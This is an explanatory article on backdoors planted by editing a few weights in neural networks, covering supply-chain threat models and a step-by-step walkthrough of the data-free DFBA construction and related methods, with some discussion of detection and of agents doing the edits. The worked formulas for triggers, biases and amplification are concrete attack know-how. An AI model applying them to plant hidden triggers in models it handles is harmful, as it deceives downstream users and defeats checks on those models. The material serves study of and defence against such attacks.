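# Backdoors made by editing a few neural network weights: how they work and how they can be found

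## What is a backdoor in a network's weights, and who could plant one?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that the network shows only when its input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs, the network works as its users expect. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might read traffic signs correctly, except that it labels any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The pattern is called the trigger, and the label the attacker wants it to produce is called the target class. Attackers can plant a backdoor by tampering with the network's training or by changing a few weights in a network that has already been trained.

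### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

One neuron produces one entry of a layer's output. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. Then it applies an activation function, very often ReLU, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. For a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

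output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neuron with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1 outputs 0.5 when its inputs are 1, 0.5 and 0, because 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5. When the inputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the sum is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.6, so the neuron outputs zero and passes nothing to the next layer. The bias works as a threshold, so the lower it is, the more closely the inputs have to match the weights for the neuron to output anything above zero. An attacker who can set both the weights and the bias can make a neuron that outputs zero for almost every input.

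Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. The grid of outputs from one filter is called a channel. We can count a filter and its channel as a single neuron, because changing the filter changes the whole channel.

Training sets the weights and biases. A program repeatedly compares the network's answers on many examples with the correct labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody picks the individual values, and in a network with millions of them, it is hard to tell what any one of them is for.

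### How to tell whether a backdoor works

Researchers evaluate a backdoor with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attacker needs to keep it almost unchanged, or the victim will notice. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, which the attacker wants to be high.

In the simplest case, the trigger is a small patch that covers part of the image. The triggered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ, where x is the original image, m is a mask with value 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the patch's pattern. Other attacks add a faint change to the whole image.

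A low ASR can be misleading because a model may give some inputs the attacker's target output even without the trigger. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, so 100 already belong to the target class. If every triggered image counts, a patch with no effect will still score about 10%. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) counts every triggered test image. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which backdoors models that take both images and text, counts only changes from the original behaviour to the attacker's, and divides by the number of inputs that did not already show the attacker's behaviour. The choice of measure hardly matters when ASR is near 100%.

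Small changes to an image can fool even a network that nobody has tampered with, but a backdoor can add a weakness far greater than any found by searching for existing ones. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested this on handwritten digits with a trigger of two by two pixels. The backdoor reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. A universal pattern of the same size, optimised to fool the model, reached 9.84%, which is roughly what a useless patch would score with ten digits.

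### Poisoned data or edited weights

The older method works through the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied a share of the training images, added the trigger and the attacker's label to the copies, and retrained the network on the mixture. The network learned the trigger as it would learn any other feature. They tested all 90 ways of making the network misread one handwritten digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. Their traffic-sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

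Poisoning is still a viable way to plant a backdoor, and the backdoor can last. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes poisoned models for software agents that kept an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% on one benchmark and 100% on another after further training on thousands of clean examples.

But poisoning is indirect, because the attacker chooses training examples and has to hope that training turns them into suitable weights. Hong and colleagues pointed out that poisoning is only one way to create a backdoor, and that someone who holds the finished model can write the weights directly. They looked for neurons that a network could do without, then strengthened a path through them from the trigger to the target class. On four image datasets, the attack success rate was at least 96%, with an accuracy loss of around 3% or less. They still used a small set of sample images to guide the changes.

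Cao and colleagues designed an attack that edits one neuron in each layer to form a chain from the trigger to the output. It uses no data or training. The attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on five image datasets. It lowered one network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from 92.22% to 91.67%.

The two methods were never entirely separate. In 2017 Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to set the network's parameters "by hand", and in one experiment they came close to doing it. They found neurons in a poisoned network that responded only to the trigger, and multiplied those neurons' input weights by a constant before another user retrained the model on Swedish traffic signs. A factor of 20 lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, which made the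 stronger backdoor easier to notice.

The biggest change since then is in the skill an attacker needs. Dabholkar and colleagues had off-the-shelf AI agents do the editing for less than $30 a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, did the same to small language models for an average of $1.74 a run. The agents in both studies worked without gradient training, and Liu and colleagues gave theirs no hint about which layer to edit.

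### Who could do it

Training a large model is expensive, so most users get one from somebody else. Gu and colleagues described two ways this happens. A user can hire a trainer, specify the network's design, and accept the result if it reaches a target accuracy on test data that the trainer never sees. Or a user can download a finished model and adapt it. In both cases the user checks accuracy on clean examples, which a backdoor does not change.

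Weight editing suits the second arrangement especially well because the attacker need not have trained the model. Anyone can publish on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, so an attacker can download a good model there, edit it, and publish the copy. Dabholkar and colleagues add that giving the copy a name one typo away from the original's could attract more downloads, and that an intruder or employee could tamper with a model already in use inside a company.

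Someone who passes a model from its original provider to users can plant a backdoor without changing any weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who only needs to be able to publish a model file. The attacker replaces the template that formats conversations for the language model, then reposts the file.

Ordinary file security can partly deal with this. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether a download matches what the publisher listed. In 2017 Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of trained models, and found 22 entries with no checksum. One popular model had a checksum that did not match the download, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. They guessed that someone had updated the model and forgotten to update the checksum. Hugging Face now offers signing and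 automatic scans, although *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, describes adoption as limited.

Even with full adoption, signatures would not help when the publisher is the attacker, because they only prove who published a file. Safe file formats and scanners stop a different attack, in which a model file runs malicious code as it loads. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they don't catch malicious behaviour stored in the weights, which is true of the file checks in use. It also claims that no format or scanner could ever catch such behaviour before the trigger appears, but researchers working on detection dispute this.

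### What each side has

The attacker always has the weights and knows the network's design, but other assumptions vary widely. Cao and colleagues give their attacker no training data, test data or access to the training process. Hong and colleagues allow a few samples from a similar source. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) assume a stronger and less common attacker, who knows the distribution of the training data.

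The defender has the delivered weights and usually some clean data. In the work of Choudhary and colleagues, the defender also knows the general method of attack, but not the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices. The defender's task is harder than the attacker's because the defender has to rule out every pattern and every class, while the attacker needs only one pattern to work.

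Choudhary and colleagues do not assume that their defender has the original model. Having it would help enormously, because the defender could subtract one set of weights from the other and see every change. If the attacker downloaded a published model, edited it and republished it, the original may still be online, though the defender has to know which model it was. A copy presented as identical to the original should not differ from it at all. Many copies differ for legitimate reasons, however, because people train models further on their own data before sharing them, and the difference then contains far more than a possible backdoor. If the attacker trained the model themselves, no clean original exists.

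### Four things that "sparse" can mean

Writers on these attacks use "sparse" in several ways, and the differences matter for detection.

A backdoor edit can change only a few of a model's weights. Dabholkar and colleagues report edits to as few as 0.0003% of them, or three in a million.

A "sparse" edit can mean one that changes few weights or one that involves few neurons. One neuron can have thousands of weights, so an edit to a few neurons can still change many weights. Liu and colleagues saw their agent edit a single neuron in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, which came to 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the total. In other runs the agent used what they call dense updates, which add one simple pattern to a whole table of weights and can change every entry. An edit can therefore be simple without being sparse in either sense.

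A direction can also be sparse. A layer's output can be treated as a point in space with one coordinate per neuron, and a direction describes how to move that point. For example, the direction (0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.8, 0) moves only two of the six coordinates. A sparse direction has few non-zero coordinates. Choudhary and colleagues carry their backdoor signal along random sparse directions with at most about √d non-zero coordinates in a layer with d inputs, or about 32 when d = 1,024.

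The edit that Choudhary and colleagues make is much less sparse if one counts the weights it changes. In a toy example, suppose the attacker edits 64 of the 1,024 neurons in a layer with 1,024 inputs. The part of the edit that carries the signal changes 32 weights in each of those neurons, or 2,048 in all. But to hide the signal, they also add random noise to every weight of each edited neuron, which changes 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 weights, about 6% of the layer. The term "sparse backdoor" could therefore mislead a defender into looking for only a handful of altered weights.

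Engineers also call a model sparse after compressing it by setting many of its weights to zero. This kind of sparsity is not in itself related to backdoors, but the two could be confused because the attack of Cao and colleagues sets many weights of its chosen neurons to zero, and they suggest counting zeros as a possible test for it.

### Why change so little, and what it costs

An attacker who takes over a neuron destroys its original function. Taking over a few neurons usually does little damage, because networks have more than they need. Hong and colleagues switched off the filters of a convolutional network one at a time and found that accuracy fell by less than 5% for about 90% of them. Spare capacity is limited, though, and the attack of Cao and colleagues lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 classes. They suspect that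 choosing neurons at random does more harm on a complex task.

A small edit also saves the attacker time and data because it needs no retraining. Cao and colleagues needed less than a second on an ordinary processor. With a graphics processor, they took 0.07 seconds for a mid-sized network, compared with more than five minutes, by their figures, for an earlier attack that relies on further training. For language models, *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) similarly explains the interest in weight editing by noting that it needs only a handful of samples and very little computation.

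An attacker who edits only a few weights must get the whole effect from them, so each change has to be larger. Suppose the attacker needs to raise the target class's score by 10. If the attacker spreads the edit over 1,000 connections that each carry a signal of 1, each weight changes by only 0.01, which would be hard to notice among the ordinary values. If the attacker uses a single connection with the same signal, its weight must change by 10, which stands out in a layer where most weights are well below 1.

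Hong and colleagues had to make their changes large enough to survive a little further training or random noise on the weights, but small enough that the victim wouldn't spot them in a plot of the weight values. They therefore kept the weights in their inserted filters below the largest value already present in each layer. This hides the individual weights, but a few neurons still carry the backdoor. If it runs through a single neuron per layer, a defender can cut off the signal completely by removing one of those neurons.

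If the attacker has done the job well, those neurons do nothing on ordinary inputs. In 2017, Gu and colleagues suggested that defenders look for parts of a network that never activate during validation and inspect what they do.

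## How does a chain of one neuron per layer work as a switch?

Cao and colleagues call their method DFBA, for data-free backdoor attack. The attacker uses no data or retraining, only arithmetic on the weights. The attacker picks one neuron in every layer except the output layer and changes its weights and bias so that the chosen neurons form a chain from the pixels to the class scores. This chain, called the backdoor path, must carry a signal whenever the trigger is in the image and no signal for almost every other image.

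The first neuron in the chain is the backdoor switch, and it alone separates triggered images from clean ones. The later neurons pass its signal on and amplify it. The output layer then adds the amplified signal to the target class's score and subtracts it from all the other scores.

### Which neurons can form the chain

In the first layer, the attacker can pick any neuron whose output depends on the pixels under the trigger. In each later layer, the attacker can pick any neuron whose output depends on the neuron chosen in the layer before. If several neurons qualify, DFBA picks one at random. The chosen neurons must be connected because the attacker passes the signal from one to the next by increasing the weight between them.

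In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before, so the rule excludes nothing. With three such layers of 64, 128 and 256 neurons, an attacker can choose from 64 × 128 × 256 chains, or about 2.1 million. A defender needs to find only one of the chain's three neurons among the 448 in these layers, because removing any one of the three breaks the path.

Cao and colleagues cover convolutional layers in an appendix. They use "neuron" to mean a single value in a channel, not the whole filter. The attacker must pick a value from a position where the filter overlaps the trigger.

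In their network for handwritten digits, the images are 28 by 28 pixels and the first-layer filters are 5 by 5, so each filter fits into the image at 24 × 24 = 576 positions. With a trigger of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, only 16 of those positions overlap the trigger, and only one covers all of it. The rule therefore excludes most positions, but it excludes no filters, because every filter passes over the corner. In the next layer, an ordinary filter takes in all the channels from the layer before, so any filter can follow any other in the chain.

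Because the filter uses the same weights at all 576 positions, editing it makes the switch respond to the trigger's pattern anywhere in the image. Cao and colleagues moved the trigger to another place and still got an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Shared weights also give each clean image 576 chances to match the pattern by accident, compared with one chance for a fully connected neuron.

Some convolutional designs restrict which filters the attacker can use in the chain. In a depthwise convolution, which is common in networks for phones, each filter takes only one channel as input, so choosing a channel usually determines the filter that follows it. The published tests of DFBA include no network of this kind.

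Skip connections make it harder to isolate the chain. In a residual network (ResNet), a block of layers adds its input to its output, so each channel contains the block's new result plus whatever the channel held before. Setting all but one of a neuron's incoming weights to zero therefore doesn't cut the neuron off, because the skip connection still brings in the old contents. DFBA's equations leave out both this addition and a ResNet's normalisation steps, which shift and rescale each channel. Four of the ten classifiers that Cao and colleagues attacked were ResNets, and the attack worked on all of them. Either they dealt with these complications or the complications did no harm, but they do not explain which.

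### Building the switch

A triggered image can show anything at all outside the patch, and the switch has to respond to every such image in the same way. The attacker therefore sets the switch's weight to zero for every pixel outside the trigger area. Its output then depends only on the pixels under the patch:

s(x) = max(0, Σ wₙxₙ + b)

Here xₙ is the value of pixel n, wₙ is its weight, b is the bias, and Σ is the sum over the pixels under the patch.

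Next, the attacker chooses the trigger's pattern to make this sum as large as possible, which takes no search. Each pixel with a positive weight gets the highest value a pixel can take, and each pixel with a negative or zero weight gets the lowest. For example, if the patch covers two pixels with weights 2 and −3, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the trigger is (1, 0). Its weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 2, the largest possible.

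The bias comes last. The attacker decides how large the switch's output should be on the trigger, and calls this value λ. Writing δₙ for the trigger's value at pixel n, the right bias is

b = λ − Σ wₙδₙ

With λ = 0.1, the example gives b = 0.1 − 2 = −1.9. Every image with the trigger now produces 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, whatever the rest of the image shows.

A clean image with the values (0.8, 0.3) at those two pixels gives 1.6 − 0.9 − 1.9 = −1.2, which ReLU turns into zero, so the switch stays off. But a clean image with the values (0.97, 0.01) is so close to the trigger that it produces a tenth of the full signal, 1.94 − 0.03 − 1.9 = 0.01.

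Cao and colleagues state the general condition in their Lemma 1. Define the weighted distance between an image and the trigger as

D(x) = Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)|

A clean image leaves the switch off if its distance D(x) is at least λ, which is 0.1 here. For (0.8, 0.3), the distance is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3, far above λ, so the switch stays off. For (0.97, 0.01), it is 2 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.09, just below λ, so the switch turns on.

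The proof depends on the trigger using only extreme values. Take a pixel with a positive weight. The trigger already has the highest possible value there, so any other value lowers the weighted sum. At a pixel with a negative weight, the trigger has the lowest possible value, and any other value again lowers the sum. Every difference from the trigger therefore pushes the same way, and a mismatch at one pixel can never make up for a mismatch at another. This is why the absolute values in D(x) are exact, and the switch's output simplifies to

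s(x) = max(0, λ − D(x))

The argument would fail for an arbitrary trigger pattern. If the attacker used (0.5, 0.5) with the same weights, the trigger's weighted sum would be −0.5, and many clean images would give a larger sum and turn the switch on more strongly than the trigger.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the construction with a filter of three by three pixels. Its weights are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 in the top row, −0.3, −0.9 and 0.6 in the middle, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 at the bottom. The trigger is white wherever the weight is positive and black elsewhere:

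| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The positive weights add up to 2.4, so with λ = 0.1 the bias is −2.3. A plain white area is at a distance of 1.3 from this trigger, a plain black one at 2.4, and a medium grey one at 1.85. All three distances are well above λ, so the switch stays off. This helps the attacker because photographs contain a lot of plain sky, shadow and wall. Swapping black and white at any single pixel of the trigger also turns the switch off, because the smallest weight in the filter is 0.1 in absolute value, which equals λ.

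### How close is too close?

The ratio of λ to the weights determines how exact a match has to be. If the two weights in the earlier example were 20 and −30, with λ still 0.1, the near miss at (0.97, 0.01) would have a distance of 0.9, so nothing would leak. Making λ ten times smaller instead would have the same effect.

Cao and colleagues give a formula for how rarely a clean input would match by accident if its pixels were independent and every value were equally likely. Suppose that the patch has e pixels and that every weight under it is at least α in absolute value. The probability p of turning the switch on then satisfies

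p ≤ (2λ)ᵉ / (αᵉ · e!)

For a patch of 16 pixels with λ = 1 and α = 1, the chance that a random input turns the switch on is at most 3.13 × 10⁻⁹, about three in a billion. This bound comes from the volume of a diamond-shaped region around the trigger. The actual chance is lower, because the trigger is in a corner of the range of possible values and only one part in 2¹⁶ of the diamond is inside that range. Counting only that part gives 1/16!, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both figures are so small mainly because of the division by 16!, a factor that grows rapidly with the number of pixels. In the two-pixel example, with λ = 0.1, about one random input in 1,200 would turn the switch on.

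Real images are not made of random pixels, though. The edges of handwritten-digit images are nearly always black. If every weight under a corner patch were negative, the trigger would be a plain black patch, and practically every clean digit would already carry it. The chance of this is one in 65,536 with 16 weights of random sign, but one in four with two. An attacker could notice the problem without any data by looking at the trigger, but not from the formula alone.

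Counting actual images is better evidence than the formula. Cao and colleagues ran the clean test images of five datasets through ten edited classifiers, for 185,260 runs in total. The path turned on in one run, on a small picture of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, in a convolutional network. It turned on for every image with the trigger.

In tests on handwritten digits with larger values of λ, up to about 2, the ASR stayed high throughout because an exact trigger always gives an output of λ. Clean accuracy fell once λ passed a certain point, because clean images had begun to turn on the switch and get the target label. Patch size had little effect, and both clean accuracy and the ASR stayed high for patches from 2 to 10 pixels wide.

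A small λ makes the switch sensitive to small errors in the trigger, which these experiments could not reveal because they pasted the trigger into the image as exact pixel values. In the nine-pixel example, the weights add up to 3.7 in absolute value. If a camera or a compressed file put each of the nine pixels off by just 3% of the full range, the distance would be 3.7 × 0.03 = 0.111, and the switch would stay off. An attacker can make the switch more tolerant by raising λ. With λ = 0.5, it would still turn on with errors of up to 13% per pixel, but many more clean images would also come close enough to turn it on. The Post-it note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a real stop sign worked because their network had learned the trigger from examples. The DFBA results give no evidence that a switch with a small λ would respond to a printed sticker.

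### From a small signal to a wrong label

An output of 0.1 in the first layer is too small to change the network's answer. The attacker enlarges it in the middle layers. For each chosen neuron there, the attacker sets every incoming weight to zero except the one from the previous neuron in the chain, sets that weight to γ, and sets the bias to zero. If sₗ is the output of the chosen neuron in layer l, then

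sₗ = γ · sₗ₋₁

The zeros stop neurons outside the chain from affecting it. In a convolutional layer with 64 input channels and 3×3 filters, the chosen filter has 576 weights, and the edit sets 575 of them to zero. The remaining weight is at the centre of the filter, so the signal stays at the same position in the image as it moves through the layers.

Setting the bias to zero matters as much. If a middle neuron kept a bias of 0.5, it would output 0.5 on every clean image, and the next layer would multiply that by γ. The target class's score would then rise on every image, with or without the trigger.

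In the output layer, the attacker sets the weight from the last neuron in the chain to +γ for the target class and to −γ for every other class. With γ = 10 and a single middle neuron, a triggered image makes the switch output 0.1 and the middle neuron output 1. The target class's score then rises by 10 and every other score falls by 10. If the network without the path would have given "stop sign" a score of 9 and the target class, "speed limit", a score of 1, the scores become −1 and 11. Without the negative weights, the gap between the two classes would move by 10 points instead of 20.

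The leak from the near miss at (0.97, 0.01) grows in the same way. Its 0.01 becomes 0.1 in the middle layer and then 1 at the output, so the gap moves by 2 points. The label changes only if the target class was already within 2 points of the highest-scoring class. A narrow band of images therefore lies between clean images that leave the switch off and images that set off the full attack. The backdoor moves the images in this band slightly towards the target class but doesn't always change their label.

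A larger γ does not affect images that leave the switch off, because zero multiplied by γ is still zero. When Cao and colleagues varied γ on handwritten digits, the ASR rose with it and then levelled off. With more layers, each one has to amplify the signal less. Increasing a signal from 0.1 to 100 takes a factor of 10 per step over three steps, but only about 1.26 per step over thirty. Each connecting weight in a deep network can therefore be modest, although a single non-zero weight among hundreds of zeros is still odd.

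The equations treat the path as isolated from the rest of the network, which leaves out two effects. First, other neurons still take input from the chosen ones through their original weights, because the edit as Cao and colleagues describe it changes only what goes into each middle neuron. On a triggered image, part of the signal therefore spreads into the rest of the network, with unplanned effects. Second, pooling layers can weaken the signal. Many image networks average each channel over all its positions before the output layer, and if the signal occupies one position in a seven-by-seven grid, averaging divides it by 49. The amplification has to be strong enough to make up for both, and it evidently was, since the ASR reached 100% in every test.

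### What happens to clean images

On an image that leaves the switch off, every neuron in the path outputs zero. A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to any sum in the next layer, so deleting it would not change the network's output for that image. Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, on any input that leaves the switch off, the edited network gives exactly the same output as the pruned classifier, which is the original network with the chosen neurons removed.

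The pruned classifier has no backdoor, so on nearly all clean images the edited network gives the same outputs as a harmless network. Cao and colleagues use the theorem to argue that several detection tests would miss the backdoor and that further training on clean images would not remove it.

But the pruned classifier differs from the original. Suppose one of the chosen neurons used to output 0.4 on pictures of cats, which added 0.8 to the score for "cat". After the edit, that 0.8 is missing, as if the neuron had been deleted. If "cat" used to lead by 0.5 on a picture, the network now misclassifies it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. It only reduces the question to how well the network does with one neuron fewer in each layer, which has to be measured.

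Cao and colleagues tested the backdoor on ten classifiers, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% in every row of the table. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and VGG16 is an older convolutional design without skip connections.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Loss in points | Clean images that turned the path on |
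|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 96.49% | 95.51% | 0.98 | 0 of 10,000 |
| MNIST | small convolutional | 99.03% | 99.01% | 0.02 | 0 of 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 81.30% | 81.01% | 0.29 | 0 of 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | small convolutional | 90.09% | 89.55% | 0.54 | 1 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.22% | 91.67% | 0.55 | 0 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.16% | 91.33% | 0.83 | 0 of 10,000 |
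| GTSRB | VGG16 | 95.83% | 95.76% | 0.07 | 0 of 12,630 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 96.74% | 96.70% | 0.04 | 0 of 12,630 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.51% | 2.62 | 0 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 74.70% | 2.68 | 0 of 50,000 |

The last two columns show that accuracy dropped even though clean images almost never turned the path on, so false alarms by the switch cannot explain the drop. If the networks behave as Theorem 1 assumes, practically all of it comes from the loss of the neurons' old functions. The fully connected digit network is the simplest case because it has a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, so the path is just the switch neuron. Taking over that neuron lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

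Whether a victim would notice the edit depends on the task. On traffic signs, it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, a net loss of about five images in 12,630. On ImageNet, the edited ResNet-50 got about 1,300 more images wrong out of 50,000. Publishers usually state their models' ImageNet accuracy, so a user who tested a downloaded copy and found it 2.6 points below the published figure would have good reason to ask why, but a user who only wanted, say, 70% accuracy would accept it.

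Another group's results suggest that the first-layer edit accounts for much of the accuracy lost on ImageNet. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) reused the switch in an attack where tampered hardware changes the label. Their simplest version edits only one neuron, in the first layer, with a trigger fitted to that neuron's weights. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for a VGG16 and 0.3 for a ResNet-18, less than half the drop from the full DFBA path on the same designs. On ImageNet, the drops were 2.3 points for a VGG16 and 1.9 for a ResNet-18, not much less than the 2.6 or 2.7 points lost with a whole path in the deeper ResNets.

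The comparison is rough because the ImageNet networks differ, but the pattern makes sense. The first layer of a ResNet-18 has only 64 filters, and every later layer depends on them, so each filter provides a larger share of the information available to the network.

DFBA chooses neurons at random, so a different choice could reduce accuracy by more or less. Cao and colleagues used the same random seed for all their experiments and give no range for these accuracy figures. It would take repeated runs to find out whether the 2.6-point loss on ImageNet is typical, or whether a better choice of first-layer filter would bring it close to zero. Cao and colleagues leave better ways of choosing neurons without data to future work. Even with random choices, DFBA lost slightly less accuracy on one digit-recognition network than the handcrafted method of Hong and colleagues.

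The method is fast because it computes each new weight directly from a formula, and a deeper network hardly slows it down. In tests by Cao and colleagues, editing a ResNet-101 took less than a hundredth of a second longer than editing a ResNet-18.

### Where the construction stops working

The attacker chooses the mask, so the patch can have any size, but the signs of the weights determine its pattern. In a greyscale image, the pattern is an irregular arrangement of black and white pixels. In a colour image, each pixel's red, green and blue values are each at their minimum or maximum, which leaves eight possible colours. The attacker therefore cannot use a particular logo or a yellow sticker as the trigger unless the signs of the weights happen to produce it.

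One way around this is to fix the pattern first and change the weights to suit it. Amgain and colleagues also tried this, and in every test it reduced accuracy more than fitting the trigger to the weights did, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, VGG16's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.2% with a fixed pattern and to 92.7% with a fitted trigger. Fixing the pattern first still does not allow every pattern. A single neuron's weighted sum only rises or only falls as a pixel gets brighter, so it cannot be largest at a medium grey. If a trigger has grey pixels, some image with more extreme pixel values will always turn the switch on at least as strongly.

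The guarantee for clean images also depends on ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for every negative sum. Many newer networks, especially transformers, use a smooth alternative called GeLU, which lets small negative values through, down to about −0.17. Cao and colleagues expect that a defender who replaced ReLU with GeLU would have only a limited effect, because the values that leak through are small and mostly close to zero, but they don't report testing this.

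The two-pixel example suggests that the effect could be noticeable. With GeLU, the clean input (0.8, 0.3) gives about −0.14 at the switch and −0.12 at the middle neuron. After the last multiplication by 10, the target class's score falls by about 1.2 points and the other classes' scores rise by the same amount. An image that belongs to the target class and was classified correctly by a margin of 2 points would now get the wrong label. The backdoor would still work on triggered images, whose sums are positive, but clean accuracy on the target class could fall, which a defender could look for. The size of the effect depends on γ and on how often clean images give sums close enough to zero for GeLU's output to be more than negligible.

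Cao and colleagues tested only image classifiers with patch triggers, and they list language models and transformers as future work. The switch compares pixels with the ends of their range. This has no direct counterpart in a language model, because each word enters the network as a fixed list of numbers that the user cannot set to extreme values.

Later designs drop different parts of this construction. Choudhary and colleagues edit neither a first-layer neuron nor any other part of the network that extracts features from the image. They search for a trigger that increases those features along a randomly chosen sparse direction, and edit the fully connected layers to respond to that direction. The attack in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) targets AI agents. It edits dormant neurons, which have little effect on the model's ordinary answers, so that a certain context in the agent's input leads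 to an action the attacker chose.

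## How else can the few weights to change be chosen?

DFBA picks its neurons at random and computes their new weights from formulas. The attacker needs no data, but has no way to avoid neurons that the network depends on. To choose more carefully, other attacks need sample images, extra training or gradients. A weight's gradient shows how much the network's error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The attacker has to run the whole network on examples to compute gradients.

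The attacks also range from changing every weight by a tiny amount to changing a single weight by a large amount.

### A small change to every weight

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, let each weight move at most ε from its original value. With ε = 0.005, a weight of 0.3 must stay between 0.295 and 0.305.

Within the limit, further training decides which way each weight moves. The training minimises a sum of two errors:

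total error = error on triggered inputs + λ · disagreement on clean inputs

The first term is small when the network assigns triggered inputs to the target class. The second is small when the network gives clean inputs the same answers as the original network did, including its mistakes. λ sets the balance between the two terms and is unrelated to the λ in DFBA's switch. After each training step, the attacker resets any weight that has moved past the limit to the limit itself, so a weight that moved from 0.3 to 0.309 is set to 0.305. Garg and colleagues assumed an attacker with the original training data, and they added a triggered copy of every training example.

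Such small changes can work because a neuron adds up all its inputs. If each of its weights can move by ε, then its sum can move by at most

ε · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

The attacker gets this full amount only if every change pushes in the right direction on triggered inputs, and the network's response to clean inputs must stay roughly the same. But in a deep network, the attacker can push again at every layer.

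The results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The trigger was a black 5×5-pixel patch, and the target class was "dog". With ε = 0.002, the attack success rate (ASR) was 18.11% for a 20-layer ResNet, 36.78% for a 32-layer one and 75.39% for a 56-layer one. A trigger with no effect would have scored about 10%, so the attack barely worked on the smallest network. With ε = 0.005, the ASR on the 56-layer network rose to 99.92%.

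A tight limit lowers accuracy. The 56-layer network classified 93.27% of clean images correctly before the attack, 89.34% after an attack with ε = 0.002, 91.95% with ε = 0.005, and 92.89% with no limit. Garg and colleagues saw similar drops in text classifiers, where the trigger was an extra word at the start of a sentence. They suspect that when the weights can change only slightly, training uses all of the allowed change for the backdoor, leaving none to preserve the original answers.

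Whether this edit counts as small depends on the measure. In the 56-layer network with ε = 0.005, the largest change to any weight was 0.22% of the size of the largest weight, but the changes together came to 7.54% of the total size of all the weights. Somebody looking at the weights one at a time would need the original model to notice the edit, and comparing the two would show differences nearly everywhere.

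### Neurons that the network can spare

Hong and colleagues make larger changes to fewer neurons. To find neurons the network doesn't need, they switch them off one at a time and measure accuracy on about 100 sample images. In fully connected layers, they can limit the choice to neurons whose removal doesn't reduce accuracy on the sample.

This test takes little compute but is coarse. With 100 images, it can't detect a drop in accuracy smaller than one percentage point. It also removes neurons one at a time, so if two neurons can each make up for the loss of the other, both will look unnecessary even though removing both would lower accuracy.

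The attacker picks the expendable neurons that already respond differently when the trigger is present. Hong and colleagues treat a neuron's outputs on clean images as one bell curve and its outputs on triggered images as another. The neuron's separation is one minus the overlap of the two curves, so it is 0 if they coincide and close to 1 if they hardly touch. The attacker keeps the 3–10% of neurons with the greatest separation in each layer. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, that is about 31 to 102, compared with one for DFBA.

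The separation is usually too small at first, so the attacker increases it by strengthening the weights from neurons already chosen in the previous layer. Suppose the trigger raises one such input by 1 on average, and this input varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. The neuron's other inputs are unrelated to the trigger and together add variation with a standard deviation of 0.4.

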